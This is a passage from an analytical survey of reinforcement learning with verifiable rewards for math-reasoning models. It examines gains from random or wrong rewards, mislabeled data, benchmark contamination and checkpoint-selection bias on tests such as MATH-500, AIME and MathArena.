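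The effect of clipping depends on the token's initial probability. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never holds this token down, but it does push the token up if its probability falls below 0.68. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping starts to hold it down once its probability rises above 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and that this raises the score if that tendency is a good one.

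### The Python habit

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on the rest. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) After training on random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code.

If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. That estimate may be too high, because the model may have used code mainly on easier problems. Still, forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points, so using code seems to help it. The same opening lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6.

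Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python". Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less well on harder benchmarks. Code is therefore only part of the explanation. Another habit they identified is avoiding repetition.

### Tests of the clipping explanation

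If clipping causes the gain, removing clipping should eliminate it. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and saw no reliable improvement over 650 steps. But when they switched off the clipping term, the results varied widely with the training seed, and some runs reached high scores by chance.

In the blog post *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training algorithms under random rewards. The score stayed roughly flat with REBEL and with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't clip. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably, but not always upward. GRPO improved the model with one seed and damaged it with another.

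They then reduced the problem to a two-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options, here with equal average rewards. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, did not come to favor either option, while GRPO drifted toward the one it had been more likely to choose at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO reinforces choices that were already likely, even without a language model, mathematics or leaked problems. It doesn't establish that clipping is the cause, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

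Chen and colleagues found evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains from random rewards in repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without it often improved, and runs with it sometimes got worse. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the runs, because under random rewards the unclipped part points in random directions and mostly cancels out over many updates, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up. If the random part were 17 times as large as the bias, the bias would have the larger total effect after about 17², or 289, updates.

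Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of their abstract, but in a February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation for the gain. The bias probably exists, but it is doubtful that it produces most of the gain, because other researchers got gains without it and losses with it. Chen and colleagues point out that the three groups used different prompts, learning rates or answer length limits, so some of the disagreement may come from the setups. Oertell and colleagues, for example, cut answers off at 1,024 tokens.

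### Training on generated arithmetic

Clipping could also help a model retrieve leaked answers, as Wu and colleagues suggest. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorized the solutions to many MATH-500 problems, the tokens in those solutions are already very probable, and training on random rewards would make them even more probable. The gain should then disappear on problems the model has never seen.

To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 expressions with five calculation steps and validated on another 300, then did the same with ten steps. The answers often had many decimals, and an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive. They therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the right answer b,

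reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

The reward formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the right answer is 6,490, an answer off by 0.5 earns a reward of about 0.75, and one off by 100 still earns 0.49.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains at most, and even smaller ones on the ten-step problems. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

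They take this as evidence that the gain on MATH-500 comes from leaked problems rather than mathematical strength. Leakage is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out mathematical strength. Long decimal arithmetic problems are new to the model, but they are also a different and probably less familiar kind of task than competition mathematics. If random rewards help only on tasks that a model nearly masters, they would fail here even if no benchmark had leaked. A fairer test would use new problems of a kind that the model already handles well.

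### Gains on familiar tasks without a known leak

*Mirage or Method?* comes close to such a test. Besides mathematics and SynLogic, it covers KOR-Bench, whose reasoning tasks depend little on prior knowledge. On its Operation tasks, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any shortened problem word for word, but both often found a right answer within several attempts. These are the scores before training, after training on random rewards and after training on correct ones:

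| Model and benchmark | Start | Random | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

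*Mirage or Method?* attributes the pattern to how well the model fits the task, measured by pass@k before training. When the fit is good, random rewards produce about half the gain of correct ones. When the fit is not good, random rewards usually produce little gain or do harm, although correct rewards still work.

The result for Qwen on Operation is good evidence that a gain from random rewards doesn't require leaked test problems. The result for Llama is much weaker evidence. Its gain of 8.8 points is barely two standard errors if the test has 250 questions, as the steps between the scores suggest. Llama also gained 8.4 points from a reward for format alone, so it may only have learned to present its answers properly. Qwen, however, gained 26.4 points from the random reward and only 10.0 from the format reward.

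A model with a high pass@k but a low pass@1 can improve a lot from any change that makes its correct attempts more frequent, but this doesn't explain why random rewards would have that effect.

### The argument from model strength

Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their sampled answers are already right. Suppose n of the G answers to a question are right. With correct rewards, the right answers together receive a certain amount of credit above the group average. With coin-toss rewards, they lose on average

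expected loss = n(G − n) / G

of that credit. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right, 3 if 12 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right.

This formula can't explain a gain. The expected loss equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards leave no credit on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less only because correct rewards would have given it less credit. The formula is also symmetric, giving a loss of 3 for either 4 or 12 right answers. It may help explain why training is smoother for strong models, which Chen and colleagues also observed.

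In their experiments, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved under random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not, although it may have seen the same leaked problems as the larger Qwen2.5-Math model. Shao and colleagues did find that the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved, but more slowly. In one run without clipping, the distilled Llama's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed when the updates became too large.

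The starting score of 65.6% looks low. The 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation scored 88.1% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit Chen and colleagues used to train the Llama model. Part of the 11-point rise could therefore come from better formatting or fewer answers being cut off. Chen and colleagues also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama base model and its teacher, so this gain alone doesn't rule out an effect from leaked problems. Model strength can't be the only factor, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is stronger than its base model but gained less.

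### Two checkpoints, identical answers and rewards

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly varied the model being trained. They used two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B and tested them on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. One version came from the end of pretraining. The other had also gone through mid-training, which added 5 billion tokens of higher-quality, more task-focused text.

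Mao and colleagues generated a set of answers from each of two checkpoints and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same answers and rewards for both, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and set.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Best run | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
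| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more in both cases, and the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint had a latent ability that the earlier one lacked, and that training can make such an ability usable without feedback about correctness.

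The best runs make this look much stronger than the means do. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points. The mean gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, for a total of 72, so the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each on average. One run this far from the rest implies a standard error of at least 4 points, so the mean is indistinguishable from zero. The mean of 13.7 in the last row depends less on a single run, since the other 15 must have gained nearly 12 points on average.

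In a second experiment, the checkpoints generated new answers during training. The same mid-training checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average, but most of that gain came from four of its eight runs, which reached 59.0% to 77.5%. The other four gained an average of at most about 3.5 points. Across all twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this checkpoint's gain of 26.8, and the mean gain exceeded 10 points for only three.

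Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards contain no information about correctness, provided that no training or selection decision uses the correct answers. Choosing the best run by its test score breaks this condition, because test scores are computed from the correct answers. The mean gain across runs is therefore the proper measure of the effect of random rewards.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and end with the answer after a hash marker. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every measured score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on meaningless questions can hardly teach arithmetic, so the model must have become better at using what it already knew. It may have learned something as simple as working step by step and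 finishing in the requested format, and Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial.

They generated the problems themselves, so leaked test problems are very unlikely to explain every gain from random rewards. Their results also show that the average gain can be close to zero even when individual runs show very large gains, which may be why single-run experiments on this question contradict each other.

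### Labels that really are wrong

A separate problem with the wrong-answer rule is that many of the "incorrect" labels from Shao and colleagues were correct, as Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognize the right answer in another form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 to find such cases, removed 16.4% of the data and found no errors in a final manual check of 100 judgments.

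They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained, all with wrong labels. It scored lower than a model trained on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for boxing its answers. Losses grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier finding invalid. In the original experiment, training on wrong labels scored 5.0 points lower than training on correct ones, and with the cleaned data the gap was 9.0 points. The mislabeled answers may explain the extra 4 points, though Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times as high. The mislabeled answers don't explain most of the 24.1-point gain, for which the format reward is a better explanation.

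Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, assigning each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer and rewarding only matches. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. This doesn't contradict the gains from coin-toss rewards, because a coin toss rewards good and bad answers equally often, while random labels reward the model for arriving at an arbitrary number.

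Bad labels also hurt models other than Qwen and tasks other than mathematics. Zhu and Kang hand-corrected 372 of 600 training examples for the task of turning questions into database queries. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than after training on the original.

### What correct rewards add

The random-reward result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a serious problem for any paper that reports a 20-point gain on MATH-500 and credits its new reward. Without a random-reward run in the same setup, readers can't tell whether the new reward mattered. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a standard control, along with tests on several model families. Results under random rewards vary so much between seeds that a single control run could easily mislead.

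Correct rewards can still improve a model far more than random ones. For the OLMo 2 checkpoint at the end of pretraining, Mao and colleagues measured a mean gain of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. *Mirage or Method?* reports a similar difference on logic puzzles. On such tasks, the model needs rewards that identify the right answers.

Random or incorrect rewards can produce gains similar in size to those from correct rewards, but in a different way. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards steadily increased the share of answers with Python code. Correct rewards increased it at first, but the share then fell as the model became more accurate without code. Correct rewards also still improved the model when answers with code earned nothing. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model trained on clean labels solved more problems than the base model at every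 number of attempts tested, while the model trained on wrong labels did so only with a single attempt.

Subtracting the gain with random rewards from the gain with correct rewards gives only a rough measure of what correctness contributed. On BBH, random rewards lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 12.5 points and correct ones raised it by 17.5. The 30-point difference includes the 12.5 points lost with random rewards, so the comparison has to include the starting score. A large difference also doesn't prove better reasoning, because correct rewards can teach a model to recall leaked answers, probably more efficiently than random rewards do. The control therefore has to be run on problems that the model has not seen.

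## Overfitting to the test sets

A model can overfit to a benchmark without ever training on its problems. If researchers use test scores to decide what to train on, which checkpoint to keep or which method to publish, their decisions will partly fit the quirks of those particular problems. The score then overstates how well the model would do on others. This can happen in three ways:

- Data curation: researchers choose training problems that resemble the test.
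- Test-set selection: researchers report whichever checkpoint or setting scored best on the benchmark.
- Shared reuse: many groups test on the same benchmark, and the methods that happen to do well there get published and copied.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, count tuning on a benchmark as a form of contamination, alongside leaked problems. Filtering test problems out of the training data does not prevent this tuning.

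Overfitting is hardest to spot when many groups reuse the same test sets, because it can happen even if every group does its own analysis correctly. If forty groups each try a worthless new method and correctly apply the usual two-sided 5% significance test, on average one of them will still find a significant improvement. In May 2026, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* listed seven benchmarks as common in recent RLVR studies, including MATH-500 and the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the last of which was about three months old.

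### The best of several equal checkpoints

Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints of exactly equal ability, and the researchers test each one once. The scores will differ by luck, and the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy. For five checkpoints the factor is 1.16, and for twenty it is 1.87. With the standard deviation of 4.8 points that the small R1 distillation showed on AIME 2024, reporting the best checkpoint creates these gains:

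| Checkpoints compared | One run each | Average of 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 2.2 |

Picking the best of ten single runs raises the reported score by more than two AIME problems on average, even though the checkpoints are equally good. The starting model's score isn't raised this way because there is only one version of it to test.

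Averaging over more runs removes most of this luck, but a checkpoint can also be truly better on these 30 problems and no better on others. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this second effect separately. They took 75 SFT runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each and randomly split the test questions in half. They picked the best checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The picked checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the final one on the half used for picking and 0.05 points higher (95% interval, −0.22 to 0.34) on the other.

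The models always chose the most probable token, so prediction noise did not contribute to this. Each half was also fairly large, with about 250 questions for MATH-500 and 660 for GSM8K. Selecting in the same way on 30 problems would probably create a gain several times as large.

Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation questions avoids the bias, but it didn't help much in these experiments either. With about 300 validation examples, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 0.01 points (−0.33 to 0.35) on independent mathematics questions. It may help more in RLVR, where accuracy can fall late in training, as it did in the $42 experiment.

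### Selection rules in published work

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which compares ways of branching a model's answers during RLVR, states how it selected checkpoints. Its researchers tested every model every 20 steps on the benchmarks they report, and they published the checkpoint with the best average. They applied this rule to the rival methods as well as their own, and an appendix gives the averages under two other rules. Using the same rule for every method makes the comparison between them fairer, but selecting checkpoints this way would still inflate a gain over the starting model.

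Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark is even worse, because no single model may have achieved all the reported scores. In *TUDUM* (2026), a project that trained a Qwen model to reason in Turkish, the reinforcement learning run reached its best AIME 2024 score at step 50. It peaked on instruction following at step 100, on the science test GPQA at step 150 and on a Turkish knowledge test at step 200. The step 50 checkpoint beat the base model on AIME 2024 but scored lower on AIME 2025 (72.2% versus 74.4%). The developers explicitly avoid presenting the separate peaks as the results of a single model.

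A cleaner procedure takes little extra work. *AIPO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method, held out part of the training data, tested its own method and the rival methods on that part every ten steps, and kept each method's best-scoring checkpoint.

### Gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

A lower score on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 is evidence of overfitting only if the gain over the starting model is also smaller. In their retest of published models, Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is very prone to overfitting, because RL-trained models scored much lower on the 2025 contest. But models without that RL training also scored lower. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 20.7% to 8.7%, and the small R1 distillation fell from 28.7% to 22.3%. The paper describes the 2025 contest as more challenging.

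An earlier version of the retest lists both contests, and subtracting the starting models' scores gives these gains in points:

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1 distillation, 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1 distillation, 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1 distillation, 1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
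| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |

(This version puts Qwen2.5-7B at 3.3% on AIME 2024. The final version has 8.0%, which would reduce Open Reasoner Zero's gain there to 11.7 points.)

DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero gained about as much on the newer contest as on the older one, so not all RL-trained models overfit. LIMR and Oat-Zero may have, since their gains vanished there.

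LIMR's two gains differ by 10.9 points. Four averages of ten runs go into that difference, so its standard error from prediction noise alone is

√((3.2² + 3.8² + 3.3² + 3.9²) / 10) = 2.3 points

and rerunning the tests would almost certainly not close the gap. The contests also consist of different problems, however, so data noise enters twice. If it is half as large as the prediction noise of a single paired run, as it was at most in Wang's measurements on MATH-500, the standard error rises to about 4.2 points. The difference is then 2.6 standard errors for LIMR and 1.8 for Oat-Zero.

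Hochlehnert and colleagues also name FastCuRL as a case of overfitting because its gain carried over less clearly to AIME 2025. But the two gains differ by only 2.9 points, about one standard error even before counting data noise. That difference isn't significant, even though one gain is significant and the other isn't.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tests the same pair of models on four AIME years, which provides a check on these estimates. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 by 8.1 points on the 2022 contest, 5.4 on 2023, 10.6 on 2024 and 13.1 on 2025. The standard deviation of these gains is 3.3 points, so two years typically differ by 4 or 5 points. AIME 2024 has no special advantage here, but Alibaba released Qwen3 after the 2025 contest, so some of the 2025 problems may also have leaked.

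### Low starting scores

The same improvement also produces a smaller gain in points when the problems are harder. Suppose training multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor in both years. LIMR's rise from 20.7% to 30.7% corresponds to a factor of 1.7. That factor would raise the starting score of 8.7% on AIME 2025 to 13.9%, a gain of 5.2 points rather than 10. LIMR instead lost 0.9 points, a shortfall of about 6 points, which is less than two standard errors. By the same calculation, Oat-Zero should have gained 3.7 points, but it gained 0.1, a shortfall of about one standard error.

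A base model score near zero can also hide an overstated gain. Open Reasoner Zero's base model solved no problems on AIME 2025, so the gain of 15.7 points is the trained model's entire score. If a bad prompt or format cost the base model correct answers, the gain includes the points it lost.

The starting model could plausibly explain what remains of the LIMR and Oat-Zero pattern. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which showed signs of having been trained on AIME 2024 problems but not AIME 2025 ones. Further training may have helped it recall the leaked problems, even if no one used the test set for selection. But SimpleRL-Zoo started from the same model and gained equally in both years, while Eurus-2-PRIME, which also started from it, lost 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and gained 5.3 on AIME 2025.

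SFT models kept their gains somewhat better. In the earlier version of the table, the five that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained an average of 21.9 points on AIME 2024 and 21.0 on AIME 2025. But Hochlehnert and colleagues suspected one of them, OpenThinker2, of overfitting through data curation. It scored lower than its predecessor on benchmarks that its developers hadn't reported, such as OlympiadBench (46.9% against 55.6%). However, it scored 15 points higher than its predecessor on AIME 2025, so its skill at contest problems wasn't limited to the 2024 set. Some of the low scores may also have been measurement errors, since OpenThinker2 is below the instruct model on Minerva in the earlier version of the table but above it in the final version.

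### Training on the test questions themselves

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, took overfitting to its limit by training on the test questions on purpose. (They are a different group from the one that studied clipping.) They applied GRPO to one copy of a model using a benchmark's training questions and to another copy using its test questions. Both copies then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

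gap = (score after training on the test questions − score after training on the training questions) / score after training on the test questions

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten evaluation runs, the results were:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
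| DeepScaler (competition problems) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gaps ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. They also stayed below 1.6% with another RL algorithm, a Llama model, three other subject areas and various settings.

Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on other questions did about as well on these benchmarks as one trained on the test questions themselves. On HeadQA, training on other questions raised the score by 23 points, and training on the test questions would have added less than half a point more. They conclude that the benchmarks can no longer measure generalization. A much more favorable reading is that the model generalizes well to similar questions, which would produce the same results.

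Both readings can be true. A gap of zero is a good sign for questions like those in training, but it isn't evidence about different ones. It also doesn't show what the model learned. Training on a tenth of the HeadQA training questions was enough to gain 20.7 points, so much of the improvement could come from a general habit, such as giving the answer in the expected form. Chen and colleagues dismiss leaked pretraining data as an explanation because the trained models beat the untrained ones, but training can also make leaked answers easier to recall.

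With SFT, the gap was much larger, between 5% and 36%, and the paper treats this as the normal result. This is a poor standard of comparison because the SFT recipe seems to have damaged the models, and a large gap between two damaged models is weak evidence about the benchmark. In five of eight cases, the model trained on the test questions by SFT scored lower than the untrained model. On MATH, for example, the larger model scored 64.2% after this training, against 68.8% untrained. In two more cases, both on HeadQA, the published scores are identical to the untrained model's to two decimals, which looks like a copying error.

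In the main experiments, RLVR training on the test questions themselves never raised scores by as much as one point more than training on similar questions. Memorizing individual questions during RLVR is therefore unlikely to explain large gains, at least with this recipe and these models.

### Stress tests for narrow training

Resemblance between training and test data matters more than identical questions, to judge by another experiment in the same paper. Chen and colleagues converted about 45,000 problems into numerical representations of their meaning and trained on 2,000 that lay close together. They then tested on five sets of 80 problems, at increasing distance from the training problems. The gains over the untrained model were:

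| Distance from training problems | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| Second | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | 1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

This is a controlled form of data curation. For the larger model, a researcher would report a gain of 7.25 points by testing only on the closest set, but a loss of 2.5 points by testing only on the farthest. Each result is weak evidence on its own, since one problem is worth 1.25 points and the loss amounts to two problems. The steady decline in gains with distance is more convincing. If distance had no effect, five gains would fall in this order only one time in 120. The two models were tested on the same problems, however, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

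Another test replaced a familiar rule in each problem with an invented one. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the model has to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the invented rule the answer is 3, but the trained model used the ordinary order and got 1. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. The paper gives no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so reinforcement learning may not have caused any of the drop.

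In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues divided problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. Models trained on harder problems generally did better overall on a balanced test of unseen problems, but each model's checkpoint was chosen by its score on that same test. The smaller model's score rose from 69.0% to 78.5% after training on the hardest problems, and some of that gain comes from choosing the checkpoint this way.

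### Rewritten grade-school problems

Researchers had tested for overfitting with newly written problems before RLVR became common. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K. For a fair comparison, the new set, GSM1k, had to be as difficult as GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Other people, asked to pick the one new problem out of five, were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

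The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped at nearly every size. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k. The best commercial models of the time showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points and still solved more than half of GSM1k.

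GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced the same year, turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. In its best-known result, as *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes it, accuracy fell by up to 65% when a problem included one added clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In October 2025, *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still found that every model it tested lost accuracy on the benchmark. Some versions of GSM-Symbolic add one or two reasoning steps, though, and a drop on those may only mean the problems are harder.

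The newest models mostly no longer show the effect. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, altered in seven ways at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, showed a collapse in performance when the researchers added distracting text, and the stronger models handled most changes in wording and format.

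### Contests newer than the model

An altered problem can often still be solved with the method that worked for the original. A new contest requires new ideas, and developers can't have tuned a model on its problems if they finished the model before the contest took place. Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena to test models on new contests. They run the models within hours or days of each contest's release and have them answer every question four times.

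They also compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for difficulty. If the score needed to reach the top 10% of human contestants fell from one year to the next, a model's score should fall correspondingly. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. This is good evidence that AIME 2024 scores are inflated, but the comparison uses only each model's total score and can't separate the effect of pretraining leaks from that of later tuning.

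New contests can also contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found such matches for eight AIME 2025 problems, most of them easy, and for one HMMT problem.

By 2026, contest problems had become too easy for the strongest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. MathArena has retired these contests from its active set, though they remain useful for testing smaller models and new training methods. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), for example, three differently trained RL models all beat their base model on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 when given few attempts per problem. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2026, the base model tied one of them and beat the other two by two and three problems.

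MathArena's replacement for final-answer contests is ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn each month from new research papers. Each edition stays active for three months. Scores for the autumn 2026 editions were:

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
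| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

All five models scored lower in October than in September, so the October questions were probably harder. Constantly replacing the questions can shift the difficulty in this way, which makes one model's change from month to month hard to interpret on its own. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model almost always scores consistently on editions from before and after its release, which it would not do if older questions had leaked on a large scale.

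The gains on these questions are also far too large for overfitting to explain. Across MathArena's three active research benchmarks, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate scores of 17.6% for o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, and 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Fresh questions can also test the gains from a single training run. Dekoninck and colleagues generated almost 6,000 questions from older papers, had a larger Qwen model answer them and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the answers. On questions from April and May 2026, the fine-tuned model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false test of mathematical claims. The training questions came from the same kind of pipeline as the test questions, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the question style.

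## Gains that survive the checks

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 is hard to attribute to noise, a weak baseline or checkpoint selection. Even if DeepSeek had scored the base model 30 points too low, which is more than the chat template lowered the Qwen base models' scores, a gain of 32 points would remain. That is still above the 23-point threshold for two single runs. Picking the best checkpoint could account for only a few of those 32 points.

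Leaked problems are harder to rule out, because AIME 2024 was online before DeepSeek finished the base model. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens, after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps. This is evidence against recall as the main cause, because a higher limit would do little to help a model repeat memorized answers. It also means that part of the gain came from using more computing time on each answer.

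Other researchers have reproduced a large gain with an open recipe. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated DAPO's training on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, using 32 graphics cards for over two weeks. Their model scored about 44% on AIME 2024. DAPO's developers had reported more than 50%, but the released DAPO model scored almost exactly the same as the reproduction in the Hochlehnert retest, where the base model scored 8.0%. Because two separate training runs produced gains of about 35 points, a lucky training seed is an unlikely explanation. Smaller gains can be just as secure if the experiment is large enough, as with plain GRPO's gain of 7.76 points over 12 training seeds.

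### Problems without a published answer

The best commercial systems now solve problems whose answers could not have been in their training data. AFP (July 2026), in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, reported perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

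FrontierMath is older than GPT-6 Astra, so that score is good evidence only if the problems stayed out of the training data. Open problems avoid this risk because they have no known solution that could leak. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. A version of the proof that a computer can check followed within a day.

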